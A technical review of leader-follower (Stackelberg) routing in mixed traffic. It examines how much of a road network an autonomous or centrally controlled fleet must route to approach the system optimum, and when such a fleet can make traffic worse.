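Bonifaci and colleagues proved that, in general networks, no strategy has a guarantee that depends on α alone. Their construction resembles a through road with k tunnels in a row. At each tunnel, a group of local drivers can use either the tunnel or their own side road, which always takes an hour. A tunnel takes no time when it carries only through traffic, but it takes an hour if all the local drivers join. At the optimum, the local drivers take the side roads and through traffic flows freely. Left to themselves,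 they use the tunnels, which are never slower for them, and through drivers can lose an hour at every tunnel.

A controller can keep its own vehicles out of the tunnels, but the network contains more local drivers than it can control. If the fleet makes up half of all traffic, local drivers make up three quarters, and through traffic still loses at least about k/3 hours. Adding tunnels increases this loss without limit, while the total travel time at the optimum does not grow. Bonifaci and colleagues then built a version with a single origin and destination, which shows that the problem isn't caused by groups of drivers having different destinations.

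This example depends on extremely sensitive roads. With 100 tunnels and the same fleet share, 3% more traffic would cause an hour's delay in a free-flowing tunnel. The example shows that no general guarantee exists for arbitrary travel times, but we can infer little from it about ordinary streets. The positive results for arbitrary travel times are no more useful in practice. When all traffic has the same origin and destination, largest latency first keeps total travel time within (n − 1)(m + 1/α) times the optimum, where n is the number of junctions, m the number of links and α the fleet's share of traffic. For a fleet with a 20% share in a small town with 100 junctions and 250 links, that bound is 25,245 times the optimum.

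The SCALE bounds for linear and fourth-power travel times are more informative, because they hold in every network. The improvement they guarantee is modest for small fleets. With linear travel times, a 20% share lowers the worst case only from 1.33 to 1.29, and a 50% share lowers it to 1.21. With fourth-power travel times, a 50% share lowers it from 2.15 to 1.70.

In the linear case, no strategy can have a worst-case guarantee more than 12% better than SCALE's. Bonifaci and colleagues showed that on a version of Braess's network, every strategy leaves total travel time at least (4 − 2α + α²)/3 times the optimum, or 1.21 times with a 20% share. They conclude that SCALE is always within 12% of the best strategy on the same network, but their proof doesn't establish this, because it compares SCALE's worst case over all networks with the best strategy's result on one network. For a 20% share,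 their formula gives a maximum difference of 6%, yet in Pigou's example total travel time is 8% longer under SCALE than under largest latency first.

Bonifaci and colleagues also proved a different kind of guarantee that holds for any network and any travel times. Roughgarden and Tardos had compared selfish routing with the best routing of twice as much traffic, and a fleet reduces that factor of 2 to 1 + √(1 − α). The controller computes the optimum for this larger amount of traffic and scales it down to the size of its fleet. With a 20% share (α = 0.2), the result is no worse than the best routing of 1.89 times as much traffic, again only a small improvement.

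All these figures are for worst cases. A fleet might improve traffic in a real network much more than it improves the bound, or not at all, and in some networks a fleet routed for everyone's benefit makes traffic slower.

### Autonomous cars that take up less road space

The strategies so far treat an autonomous car like any other. If autonomous cars can follow each other more closely, a road's travel time also depends on which vehicles are using it. Kolarich and Mehr (2022), in *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks*, extended SCALE to this case. They used the linear travel-time function

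t = a·f + c·h + b

where a and c are the delays that one more autonomous car and one more human-driven car cause. Their ratio μ = a/c measures how much road space an autonomous car takes up compared with an ordinary one. If μ is 1/2, two autonomous cars slow the road as much as one human driver.

Under the SCALE strategy, the controller first computes the optimum for the mixed traffic. It then takes the total optimal flow on each link, counting both kinds of car, and sends a fraction α of that number of autonomous cars there. This is simple, but it may give up some of the possible benefit, because the optimum might put most autonomous cars on one road and most human drivers on another, while SCALE spreads the fleet across both.

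Earlier work showed that the price of anarchy is at most 4μ/(4μ − 1) when both kinds of car choose their own fastest routes and μ is above 1/4. With μ = 1/2 the bound is 2, compared with 4/3 when all cars are alike. The ratio can be higher because the optimum also puts compact traffic where it helps most, which drivers seeking the fastest route have no reason to do. A higher ratio doesn't mean that traffic with autonomous cars is slower in absolute terms.

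With SCALE, the bound for μ = 1/2 falls to about 1.80 at a fleet share of 20% and 1.52 at 50%. It reaches 1 when every car belongs to the fleet, and it matches the earlier SCALE bound when all cars take up the same space. Kolarich and Mehr proved that their strategy reduces the upper bound on the price of anarchy, though they say it reduces the price of anarchy itself. They leave open how close the actual worst case comes to the bound.

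The travel-time function also overstates the benefit of small fleets. It gives every autonomous car the same advantage however few others are nearby, even though that advantage is supposed to come from platoons, groups of autonomous cars driving close together.

### What the controller has to know

To compute the optimum, the controller needs to know how many vehicles travel between each origin and destination and how traffic affects travel time on every link. To search for a better plan than the simple strategies, it must also predict the equilibrium that would follow each plan it considers. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* adds that human drivers must then reach that equilibrium, which assumes they behave as the model expects.

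Mistakes can turn a helpful plan into a harmful one. Suppose the controller in Pigou's example relies on measurements taken during roadworks, but the fast road now takes only 0.4x hours. Total travel time is lowest, at 0.4, when everyone uses the fast road, as they would without control. Largest latency first still sends the fleet down the slow road, so fleet passengers travel for an hour instead of 24 minutes. Human drivers save about 5 minutes each, but total travel time rises by 14%. SCALE sends half as many vehicles down the slow road, and the total rises by 6%.

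Errors about demand can also do harm, though in this example they only cancel the benefit. If half the human drivers stay at home on a public holiday, the remaining 0.4 take the original fast road and the fleet's 0.2 take the slow one, for a total of 0.36. The total would have been the same if the fleet had also taken the fast road.

One response is to include the uncertainty in the model. *Congestion Mitigation in Vehicular Traffic Networks with Multiple Operational Modalities* (2026) describes a repeated leader-follower game in which the system and the vehicles have different information about the roads. The system has beliefs about travel times and minimises the expected total. This helps when the beliefs are roughly right, but a controller with no information that the roadworks have ended will still send vehicles by the wrong route.

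The fleet share may also change. Most work on leader-follower routing assumes that centrally controlled vehicles always follow their assigned routes. *TASR* (2024) considers travellers who lose trust in the system and eventually leave it because they repeatedly get slower routes than people who choose their own. Passengers in an autonomous fleet may similarly switch to another operator or drive themselves, so a plan that works with a 20% share could reduce the share it depends on.

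A controller could learn from experience instead of modelling everything in advance. In *Follower Agnostic Methods for Stackelberg Games* (2023), the leader announces a strategy, waits while the followers adapt, observes the result and adjusts. It doesn't need to know how many people travel between each origin and destination, or what game the followers are playing. *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions* (2014) also lets the controller experiment, to bring about a chosen traffic pattern when travel-time functions are unknown. This proved significantly harder with controlled vehicles than with tolls. The controller could try to infer functions that predict the same responses as the real ones, but even checking whether two known sets of functions predict the same responses is NP-hard.

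Learning by experiment is slow on real roads because human drivers may take days or weeks to respond to each change. Small experiments can also mislead. The follower-agnostic method looks for a local optimum, a plan that small adjustments can't improve. In the two-road example where the fast road takes 1.25x hours, a controller with a 30% fleet share might start with all its vehicles on the fast road and move a few at a time to the slow one. Human drivers would take their places on the fast road, so total travel time would not change until more than two thirds of the fleet had moved. A controller that stopped when the first few changes made no difference would miss the improvement, even though its fleet was large enough to achieve it.

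## How many vehicles must be controlled to reach the optimum

Finding the best plan for a small fleet is NP-hard, but working out how large a fleet must be to reach the system optimum is much easier. Sharon and colleagues found a method that works on any road network.

The method starts from the optimum, for which standard software can compute the number of vehicles on each link and the link's travel time. At those travel times, human drivers will stay on their routes only if no other route is faster, so the fleet has to supply all the vehicles on the slower routes. The required fleet is smallest when as many human drivers as possible are on the fastest routes.

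In Pigou's example, the optimum puts half the traffic on each road. Human drivers will accept the fast road but not the slow one, so half of all vehicles must belong to the fleet.

In a real network the routes overlap, and Sharon and colleagues use a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve even when it is very large. Let R(s,t) be the number of vehicles travelling from s to t, and f\*(e) the optimal flow on link e. The program chooses two sets of numbers: r(s,t), the human drivers among those R(s,t) vehicles, and x(s,e), the human drivers from origin s who use link e. It maximises the total number of human drivers, Σ r(s,t), under four constraints:

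1. 0 ≤ r(s,t) ≤ R(s,t). Human drivers cannot outnumber the vehicles making the trip.
2. For each origin s and every other junction v, the sum of x(s,e) over links into v, minus the sum over links out of v, equals r(s,v). Drivers who enter a junction either leave it again or have arrived.
3. Σ x(s,e) ≤ f\*(e), summing over all origins. Human drivers alone never exceed the optimal flow on a link.
4. x(s,e) = 0 unless link e is on a route from s that, at the optimum, has both the shortest travel time and the lowest marginal cost.

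The marginal-cost condition is needed because the optimum uses only routes with the lowest marginal cost. A human driver on any other route would take up space that the optimum allocates to someone else's trip.

The fleet must make up the rest of the traffic, so the required share is 1 − Σ r(s,t)/Σ R(s,t). In Pigou's example, constraint 3 allows at most 1/2 of the traffic to be human drivers on the fast road, and constraint 4 allows no human drivers on the slow one, so the required share is again one half. A fleet this large doesn't have to commit to its routes first. At the optimum, neither a social controller nor any human driver can do better by changing routes, so the optimum is also an equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

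### Required shares in real networks

Sharon and colleagues applied the program to six standard test networks, using the BPR formula for travel times.

| Network | Links | Required fleet share | Travel time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | 76 | 13.0% | 3.8% |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 258 | 19.7% | 3.0% |
| Anaheim | 914 | 19.8% | 1.8% |
| Chicago Sketch | 2,950 | 27.3% | 2.3% |
| Philadelphia | 40,003 | 49.6% | 3.4% |
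| Chicago regional | 39,018 | 53.3% | 5.1% |

The savings are small for the number of trips that must be controlled. In the Chicago regional network, the controller would have to route about 726,000 of 1.36 million trips to shorten the average trip from 24.7 minutes to 23.5. In Anaheim, it would have to route a fifth of all trips to save about 14 seconds per trip.

In the table, larger networks require controlling a larger share of vehicles. Sharon and colleagues suggest that the optimum uses more routes in a larger network, but the number of those routes that are also the fastest grows more slowly. The level of detail in the map probably matters too. Chicago Sketch, a simplified model of the Chicago region, has nearly as many trips as the regional network but requires only about half the share that the regional network does.

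Chen, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Path Controlling of Automated Vehicles for System Optimum on Transportation Networks*, developed a similar program in parallel and applied it to 11 networks. The required share ranged from 14.0% in part of Berlin to 56.6% in Terrassa, Spain. They found no clear relationship between this share and network size. The Berlin network has more than twice as many links as Anaheim but needs a smaller share. However, none of the 11 has more than 3,264 links, so very large networks may still need more. Chen and colleagues stress that most of the networks, eight of the 11, need less than 23%, but five of those eight are parts of Berlin, and some of these parts overlap.

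In both programs, drivers switch routes to save even a fraction of a second. Chen and colleagues show how misleading this can be with two roads that are identical except that one takes two seconds longer when empty. At the optimum, traffic divides almost evenly and the slower road takes one second longer. The fleet must therefore supply all the traffic on the slower road, nearly half the total, even though the user equilibrium was already almost as good. Real drivers would hardly notice a one-second difference, so a controller could probably get very close to the optimum in most cities with less than the required share.

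In some networks, no vehicles need to be controlled. On a one-way grid, all routes between two points may take the same time when empty. If they also take the same time in traffic, their congestion delays are equal. Under the BPR formula, equal delays mean equal externalities, so user equilibrium is already optimal.

Depending on the amount of traffic, the controller may need every vehicle or none. In the six-vehicle version of Braess's paradox, any vehicle could save two minutes by leaving the optimal split for the connecting link, so the controller would need all six. With ten vehicles, five on each original route, trips take 105 minutes, and a driver who switched to the connecting link would need 121, so no control is necessary. Chen and colleagues found that more traffic raised the required share in most of their city networks but could lower it in Sioux Falls and Terrassa.

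They also combined the fleet with tolls that depend on a driver's whole route, which reduced the required share to below 1% in 10 of the 11 networks. The tolls collect no money because they are so high that human drivers avoid the tolled routes altogether. Drivers are left with one route for each trip, or several that take equally long. Most of the control in this scheme comes from the tolls, which the city could enforce only by tracking every human driver's route.

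### How much time is there to save?

*Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy* (2025) uses the same kind of model and also reports small gaps between user equilibrium and the system optimum, from 1% in Anaheim to 4% in Sioux Falls. This is only a weak check on the earlier figures, because it uses several of the same test networks.

Saving a few per cent of travel time can remove a larger share of the delay. On a road at capacity under the BPR formula, congestion accounts for 13% of travel time, so a 3% saving would remove almost a quarter of the delay. Better routing cannot remove most of the rest. *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, a comparison of five cities, attributes congestion mainly to the density and distribution of the population and the ratio of travel demand to road supply.

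An estimate from recorded trips is much higher. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) used data on thousands of students' daily journeys in Singapore and put the price of anarchy between 1.11 and 1.22. At those values, the best routing would save 10% to 18% of travel time. The students' choices were nearly optimal for them individually, so bad route choices probably explain little of the difference from the models. But the data cover school trips in one city, so the estimate may not apply to traffic as a whole.

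### What smaller fleets achieve

A fleet may recover most of the wasted time well before it is large enough to reach the optimum. In Pigou's example, a 10% share recovers 36% of the waste, 20% recovers 64%, 30% recovers 84% and 40% recovers 96%. The last vehicles add little because the marginal costs of the two roads are almost equal by then. But if the fast road takes 1.25x hours, the first 20% recovers none of the waste, and the fleet needs a 60% share to reach the optimum.

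In *Mitigating the impact of selfish routing* (2018), Zhang and Nie propose an "optimal-ratio control scheme" that penalizes both control and travel time, and chooses what fraction of the vehicles to control between each origin and destination. The controlled vehicles take the routes with the lowest marginal cost, and the others take the fastest routes. In every network Zhang and Nie tested, controlling a minority of vehicles brought traffic very close to the optimum, and in some cases less than 10% was enough. The algorithm finds only a local optimum, but it reached very similar solutions from different starting points.

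Houshmand, Wollenstein-Betech and Cassandras (2019), in *The Penetration Rate Effect of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, simulated a fleet that minimises its own travel time. They computed the fleet's best routes, then the human drivers' response, and repeated both steps until traffic settled. On a Braess network with 4,000 vehicles an hour, small fleets didn't change anyone's travel time, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that even a small fleet can ease congestion. As the fleet grew, both groups saved time, and travel time was 18.9% lower when every vehicle belonged to the fleet.

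They also simulated the motorways of eastern Massachusetts, with 56 pairs of origin and destination and up to three routes for each. Average travel times fell for both fleet vehicles and human drivers, and fell further as the fleet's share of traffic rose, but trips between two heavily used pairs became about 1% slower.

More recent work mostly considers human drivers who receive route advice. *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) describes a system that learns how likely drivers are to follow its advice and adjusts its recommendations to match. Travel time came within 2% of what perfect compliance would achieve. Accounting for noncompliance made little difference in that network, since a simpler system that assumed everyone would comply did only 0.2% worse.

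The best evidence on controlling a small share of vehicles comes from real roads. Arora and Kreidieh (2026), in *The power of collaboration*, describe an experiment that Google ran in ten US cities over six months. In each city, the researchers selected about 100 often-congested road segments. On some days Google Maps worked as usual, and on others it steered drivers away from those segments if another route took about as long. This changed the recommended route for fewer than 2% of observed trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the selected segments and by about 0.35% across all affected roads, including those that received the diverted traffic. At the busiest times, speeds across all affected roads rose by 0.5%.

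These gains are small, but they came from very few trips, and the drivers gave up little because the alternative routes took about as long. The design is weak as a test of permanent control because Google switched between the two kinds of routing from day to day, so other drivers had little chance to learn that the selected roads had become faster. If the change were permanent, some of them might move to those roads and cancel part of the improvement.

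### Which trips matter most

Google could choose which trips to divert, and the linear program behind the table of required shares also picks the vehicles that are most useful to control. A passenger fleet can't choose this way. Suppose a quarter of all trips are between two towns joined by Pigou's two roads, and every other trip has only one route. The program would control half of the trips between the towns, or 12.5% of all traffic. A fleet with the same share of every kind of trip would need 50% of all traffic.

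Sharon and colleagues' method can also test a particular fleet. Instead of maximising r(s,t), the user sets it to the actual number of human drivers making each trip and checks whether all the constraints can still hold. This is more useful to an operator than the minimum share. The controller can sometimes choose which trips to control, as Chen and colleagues show with a small network of nine junctions. It must control 78.7% of all traffic in that network, but it can take 9% from one pair of places and 40% from another, or 20% and 29%, with the rest unchanged.

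Zhang and Nie found that a trip's priority for control depended mostly on the layout of the network rather than on how many people made the trip. For example, if every route between two places crosses the same bridge, rerouting vehicles between those places does not reduce traffic on the bridge, however many vehicles the controller has.

*Demand and Congestion in Multiplex Transportation Networks* estimates how much removing one driver would benefit the rest of Riyadh's traffic. The benefit varied widely across the city and was large when the removed driver lived in the residential southwest or worked downtown. Removing a driver is not the same as rerouting one, but these results suggest where a controller might first look for vehicles to reroute. Selecting vehicles also works when they learn their own routes. In Ingolstadt, Psarou and colleagues got close to the full effect by rewarding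 only the most influential 40–50% of autonomous vehicles for considering their marginal cost.

### What static models leave out

The required shares above come from static models, which don't distinguish between vehicles that use the same road at different times in the rush hour. When there is a queue, the delay a vehicle causes depends on when it arrives. Suppose a bottleneck lets through one vehicle every two seconds and has a queue for an hour. A vehicle that arrives as the queue begins to form delays each of the 1,800 vehicles behind it by two seconds, an hour in total, while one that arrives just before the queue clears delays almost nobody. A fleet could therefore reduce total delay much more by diverting vehicles early in the rush hour than by diverting the same number evenly throughout it. It could reduce delay further still if a few diversions stopped the queue from reaching a junction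 and blocking other roads.

Static models also assume that departure times are fixed. If a fleet speeds up traffic at eight o'clock, some people who used to leave at seven to avoid the congestion will start leaving later, and traffic at eight may slow down again. These people still benefit because they can travel when they want to, but travel time alone would not measure this benefit. A controller that could postpone some of its own trips, such as deliveries, could also reduce queues without sending anyone by a slower route.

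Faster roads can also attract trips that people would otherwise have made by train, to somewhere closer, or not at all. Transport planners call this induced demand. It cancels more of the time saving on more congested roads. Suppose better routing cuts travel time by 5%, and each 1% fall in travel time brings 0.5% more trips. Under the BPR formula, the extra traffic reduces the saving to about 4% on a road at capacity, and to about 2% on a road with traffic at twice its capacity, where each extra vehicle causes much more delay.

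The extra trips benefit the people who make them, which offsets some of the lost time. But a city that adopted fleet routing mainly to cut travel times or emissions would see smaller reductions than a model with fixed demand predicts. In most of the networks that Chen and colleagues tested, the additional traffic would also increase the share of vehicles that the controller must control to reach the optimum.

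## When routing for the common good makes traffic worse

A fleet that routes every vehicle to reduce total travel time can increase it instead. This happens when fleet vehicles leave a busy road to relieve congestion and human drivers take their place.

Suppose 200 vehicles travel between two towns by two routes. Each route has a narrow link, which takes x/10 minutes when x vehicles use it, and a wide link, which always takes 10 minutes. The narrow link comes first on one route and last on the other. A connecting link, which takes no time, lets drivers use both narrow links and neither wide one. There is also a bypass that always takes 29 minutes.

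With human drivers only, 100 take each of the two original routes and every trip lasts 20 minutes, for a total of 4,000 minutes. No driver would save time by using the connecting link, because the two narrow links together also take 20 minutes.

Now a fleet replaces half the drivers on each route. A fleet vehicle on either route spends 20 minutes there and delays the others on its narrow link by a total of 10 minutes, so it adds 30 minutes to total travel time. On the bypass it would add only 29, so the controller moves 10 vehicles there, 5 from each narrow link, and total travel time falls to 3,995 minutes. But the two narrow links together now take 19 minutes, half a minute less than either original route, so human drivers start crossing the connecting link to use both. Once 10 of them do, each narrow link carries 100 vehicles again and the total rises to 4,090 minutes. Moving vehicles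 to the bypass again seems to save time, so the controller moves 10 more.

After ten rounds the whole fleet is on the bypass and every human driver uses both narrow links. Fleet passengers travel for 29 minutes, human drivers still travel for 20, and the total is 4,900 minutes. No fleet vehicle could reduce that total by going back alone. Even a controller directing all 200 vehicles could have saved at most 5 minutes in total.

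*Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (Brown and Marden, 2019) uses a network of the same shape to study tolls. The bypass in that network takes the equivalent of 30 minutes, which leaves vehicles indifferent between moving and staying. The harm is therefore possible, and it would be certain if the bypass took 29 minutes.

### Two groups that compare different things

Yi and Wei, in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, describe where such a process ends. Let x be the number of vehicles on a link, counting both groups. At equilibrium:

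- human drivers use only routes with the lowest travel time, the sum of t(x) over the route's links;
- fleet vehicles use only routes with the lowest marginal cost, the sum of t(x) + x·t′(x).

If every vehicle followed the second rule, traffic would reach the system optimum. When only some do, the outcome depends on the network.

A network can have several equilibria. On two identical roads, for example, the fleet can use either road as long as total traffic divides evenly. But Yi and Wei prove that all the equilibria put the same total traffic on each link if travel times have the form kxⁿ + b, as in the BPR formula, with the same n everywhere. If the totals differed, whether a fleet had made traffic worse might depend on which equilibrium one looked at.

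When travel times are convex, central control leads to the same equilibria as separate vehicles that each try to reduce total travel time. With human traffic held fixed, total travel time is then a convex function of the fleet's routes, so if no single vehicle can reduce it by changing routes, no coordinated change can either.

Yi and Wei compute the equilibrium by optimising the fleet's routes against fixed human traffic, letting human drivers respond, and repeating. An operator would do much the same by planning each day's routes from the previous day's traffic. The procedure is not guaranteed to converge in general, but it did in all their experiments.

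### Networks where the fleet can only help

If no route carries more human drivers after the fleet arrives than it did before, the controller could restore the old traffic pattern by filling the gaps with its own vehicles. Any other pattern it chooses therefore can't have a higher total than before. This condition fails in the 200-vehicle example because 100 human drivers end up on a route that none of them used at first.

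Yi and Wei show that the condition always holds on parallel roads, and on sets of parallel roads joined in series. If human drivers replace the fleet's vehicles one road at a time, starting from the equilibrium with the fleet, the new drivers on slower roads move to the fastest ones, and no existing human driver has to leave a road. Every road therefore ends up with at least as many human drivers as it had with the fleet.

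The 200-vehicle network is close to this safe class. If the connecting link is shrunk to a junction and vehicles can take both wide links in one trip, the network becomes two pairs of parallel roads in series, plus the bypass. A fleet of 100 then leaves the total at 4,000, and a fleet of 150 cuts it to 3,500. The harm in the original network comes from the lack of a route over both wide links, which in a real town might be caused by a banned turn.

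On some other networks, the fleet makes no difference. Yi and Wei show that fleet vehicles rank routes exactly as human drivers do if travel times have the form above and all routes take the same time when empty, as they may on a one-way grid. User equilibrium is then already optimal, so total travel time is the same at every fleet share.

*Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* contains a broader theorem: in any series-parallel network where all vehicles can use all routes, increasing the share of altruistic vehicles never increases total travel time. The theorem is false. One counterexample has a bypass next to a two-stage road, where drivers choose between A and B in the first stage and between C and D in the second. All four combinations are open to everyone. At first, all 430 vehicles are human-driven, and then 18 of the 430 belong to a fleet.

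| Road | Travel time (seconds) | Vehicles, all human | Vehicles, with the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4x | 160 | 161 |
| B | 560 + 4x | 20 | 21 |
| C | x | 170 | 164 |
| D | 110 + 6x | 10 | 18 |
| Bypass | 560 + x | 250 | 248 |

Every trip takes 810 seconds without the fleet. The 18 fleet vehicles all take B and then D, which has a marginal cost of 1,054 seconds, compared with 1,056 for the bypass. Their trips take 862 seconds, human drivers' trips take 808, and the total travel time rises from 348,300 to 348,412 seconds. The fleet speeds up C, which draws human drivers off the bypass and adds traffic to the first stage, where travel time on A rises sharply with traffic. The increase in total travel time is only 0.03%, but it means that the guarantee doesn't extend to all series-parallel networks.

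### When a small fleet slows traffic down

For networks outside the safe classes, Yi and Wei give a test. It applies when travel times are linear, all traffic has the same origin and destination, and the route with the lowest marginal cost is one that no human driver uses. (There are some technical conditions as well.) A small enough fleet will then put all its vehicles on that route, and total travel time rises if

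(T_new − T) + γ > 0

Here T is everyone's travel time before the fleet arrives and T_new is the time on the new route. The difference is the sacrifice each fleet passenger makes. The second term, γ, is the combined change in human drivers' travel time for each vehicle the fleet diverts. It is usually negative, meaning that human drivers save time. In the 200-vehicle example, the sacrifice is 9 minutes and γ is zero, so each diverted vehicle adds 9 minutes to total travel time.

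Their own example adds a direct link from start to finish to the network from Braess's paradox. When the travel time on this link is 11 + 7x, total travel time falls as the fleet's share grows, except over some ranges where it stays constant. They then change the link's travel time to 18.3 + x, which makes it slower when empty but less sensitive to traffic. With this change, total travel time rises until the fleet's share reaches about 5%.

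With the parameters in the paper, a trip takes 13.89 units of time before the fleet arrives. Each diverted vehicle loses 4.41 units and saves human drivers a combined 4.38. The saving is smaller than the loss because human drivers change routes in response. For every 100 vehicles the fleet diverts, about 22 more human drivers take the route across the connecting link, which uses the most congested roads.

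At the worst point, a fleet share of about 4.5%, fleet passengers travel 32% longer than before and human drivers save 1.4%. Total travel time rises by less than 0.1%, which hardly matters for the city, but the fleet's passengers lose a lot of time without any overall benefit. Beyond that share, the fleet also starts to use another route, and total travel time begins to fall.

### Is there a rule that is safe on every network?

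Replacing marginal cost with a better formula can't avoid these cases if the formula ignores the rest of the network. Brown and Marden prove this for tolls. They consider rules that set each road's toll from that road's travel-time function alone, when drivers differ in how much they care about tolls and the planner doesn't know how much. Any such rule that reduces the worst-case price of anarchy makes traffic slower on some network.

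The result also applies to fleets because a driver who pays a toll of x·t′(x), and gives it full weight, compares routes exactly as a fleet vehicle does, while a driver who ignores tolls compares them as an ordinary human driver does.

In their proof, Brown and Marden first test toll rules on small networks where traffic is already optimal, so a toll can only do harm. The only rules that do no harm on these networks charge κ₁·t(x) + κ₂·x·t′(x), where κ₁ and κ₂ are constants within certain limits. If κ₂ is zero, the toll is proportional to travel time and changes nobody's route. If κ₂ is positive, they construct a version of the bypass network that gets slower when half the drivers respond strongly to tolls and the other half barely respond.

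Parallel roads, alone or in series, are again an exception. The theorem also doesn't cover a controller that knows the layout of the network, as a real fleet operator would.

*Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) bounds the harm an altruistic fleet can do in series-parallel networks where some vehicles may not be allowed on every road. If travel times are polynomials of degree d, a fleet with share α can multiply total travel time by up to 1 + dα when α is at most one half, and by up to 1 + d(1 − α) above that. The bound is highest at an even split, where it is 1.5 for linear travel times and 3 for fourth-power ones. The corresponding bounds on the price of anarchy, which apply to a fully selfish population, are 1.33 and 2.15, so in this sense a half-altruistic population can do more damage than a fully selfish one.

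When travel times are linear functions of traffic, the worst case has three parallel roads. The first takes 2x hours when a fraction x of the traffic uses it, the second always takes an hour but is closed to the fleet, and the third always takes just under two hours. At first, half the traffic, including the whole fleet, is on the first road, and everyone travels for an hour. Each fleet vehicle there adds two hours to total travel time, including its own hour, so the fleet moves to the third road. Human drivers from the second road take its place and still travel for an hour. The example depends on the restriction, because routing for the common good does not make traffic worse on parallel roads that are all open to everyone. Real fleets may well face such restrictions, for example if regulators approve them only for certain roads.

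#### Caring a little less about other drivers

In *The Tradeoff Between Altruism and Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Hill and Brown propose a compromise in which fleet vehicles compare routes by t(x) + w·x·t′(x), where w is a weight between 0 and 1 on the delay to others. A lower weight reduces the harm that a fleet can do in mixed traffic, which is at most a factor of 1 + wdα, but it also gives up some of the benefit once every vehicle belongs to the fleet. They choose the weight at which the worst harm at a half share equals the worst price of anarchy at a full share. Solving their equation gives a weight of about 0.29 for linear travel times and 0.22 for fourth-power ones.

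| Travel times | Weight w | Worst total at a half share, relative to selfish traffic | Worst total at a full share, relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Linear | 0.29 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Linear | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Fourth power | 0 | 1 | 2.15 |
| Fourth power | 0.22 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Fourth power | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The designer doesn't need to know the fleet share to use this weight, which helps because the share will change over time. The lower weight would also have prevented the damage in two of the examples above, the 200-vehicle network and the one that Yi and Wei study, because fleet vehicles take the detour in those networks only if w is above about 0.9.

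The choice of weight is somewhat arbitrary, though. It balances two ratios with different baselines, and each ratio comes from a worst case that may be very different from a particular city. An operator with a 5% share has little reason to prepare for the network that is worst at a 50% share.

### Why a leader need not do harm

The harm in these results arises in the simultaneous game, where the controller treats human drivers' routes as fixed. The results are therefore consistent with the theory of leader-follower routing, in which a controller with the same goal never has to make traffic worse.

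A leader can always give each fleet vehicle the route of the driver it replaced. The remaining human drivers then face the same travel times as before and have no reason to change routes, so total travel time stays the same. The leader will choose another plan only if it is at least as good. The leader can also copy the outcome of the simultaneous game when that is better.

This argument assumes that the fleet makes the same trips as the drivers it replaced, that it is allowed to use the same roads, and that the leader correctly predicts how human drivers will respond.

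A controller that commits first also needs to anticipate how human drivers will respond. Largest latency first and SCALE both commit first, but they take their routes from the system optimum without checking what human drivers will do. In the 200-vehicle network, the optimum has 10 vehicles on the bypass. With a fleet of 100, largest latency first sends all 10 there and SCALE sends 5. Human drivers fill the gaps, and the totals rise to 4,090 and 4,045.

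Bonifaci and colleagues cite a proof by Correa and Stier-Moses that a leader doesn't increase the price of anarchy if it never sends more vehicles down a link than would use it under optimal routing. Both strategies meet this condition. But the price of anarchy here describes the worst-case network, so a strategy can leave it unchanged and still slow traffic on a network where traffic was nearly optimal.

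The leader must also want to reduce everyone's travel time. Goldberg and Polpinit (2007), in *The Price of Selfish Stackelberg Leadership in a Network Game*, found that even in simple networks, a leader that cares only about its own traffic can often gain by committing to its routes first, while increasing total travel time.

Even a perfect leader may be unable to reduce total travel time if it controls too few vehicles. In *Stackelberg thresholds in network routing games or the value of altruism*, Sharma and Williamson (2009) study how much traffic a leader must control to achieve any reduction. In the 200-vehicle network, it must control more than 100 vehicles. Below that threshold, the leader's best plan is to leave all vehicles on their original routes, whereas a fleet that treats human traffic as fixed increases total travel time from its first ten vehicles onwards.

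### How much does the controller need to know?

A fleet operator should therefore judge a diversion by how traffic will be after human drivers respond to it. Avoiding harm takes much less knowledge than improving traffic, so it may not require a model of the whole city.

To copy the old traffic pattern, the controller needs only a record of the routes drivers used to take. Such records go out of date as roads and travel patterns change, and after a few years with a large fleet there may be no recent all-human traffic to copy. In that case, the controller can send each vehicle by the currently fastest route, using information that any navigation app has. Its vehicles then behave like human drivers, and traffic settles at the user equilibrium.

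To go further, the controller needs a test of whether a diversion will help. Yi and Wei describe theirs as easy to verify, and the arithmetic is simple once the inputs are available. But the test requires data on which routes human drivers use and how steeply travel time rises on every link, and it covers only linear travel times and very small fleets.

A controller could instead run a trial, diverting a few vehicles and comparing the time they lose with the time that human drivers gain. The loss is easy to measure, but the gain is hard to measure because it is spread over everyone else. In the network that Yi and Wei study, diverting 1% of traffic shortens each human driver's trip by about 0.3%, and the time lost and the time gained differ by less than 1%. Google's experiment in ten US cities took six months to measure a change in speed of about that size. A trial would therefore struggle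 to tell a slightly harmful diversion from a slightly helpful one, though a mistake would also do the city little harm. Large harm is easier to detect, as in the 200-vehicle network, where human drivers' travel times end up unchanged while fleet passengers lose 9 minutes each.

The trial has to last long enough for human drivers to respond. In that network, a controller that measured traffic immediately after each move would record a 5-minute drop in the total each time and approve all ten moves, but the total would reach 4,900 minutes once drivers had responded.

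A controller may need many experiments to bring about a chosen traffic pattern, rather than just judge a single diversion. *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions* leaves open how many it would need on a general road network.

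## Who takes the slower routes, and how the burden can be shared

A controller that has found a helpful diversion still has to decide whose vehicles to divert. At the system optimum, people making the same trip often have different travel times, and the vehicles on the slower routes come from the fleet with the social objective. The fleet's passengers may object and can stop using it. *Adaptive Incentive-Compatible Navigational Route Recommendations in Urban Transportation Networks* (2024) points out that a navigation app that minimised total travel time would face the same problem.

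A passenger on a slow route may be worse off than other passengers, or worse off than before the scheme began. In Pigou's example, travellers on the slow road are worse off than the other travellers but no worse off than before. At the optimum their trip takes 60 minutes and the others' takes 30, whereas every trip used to take 60.

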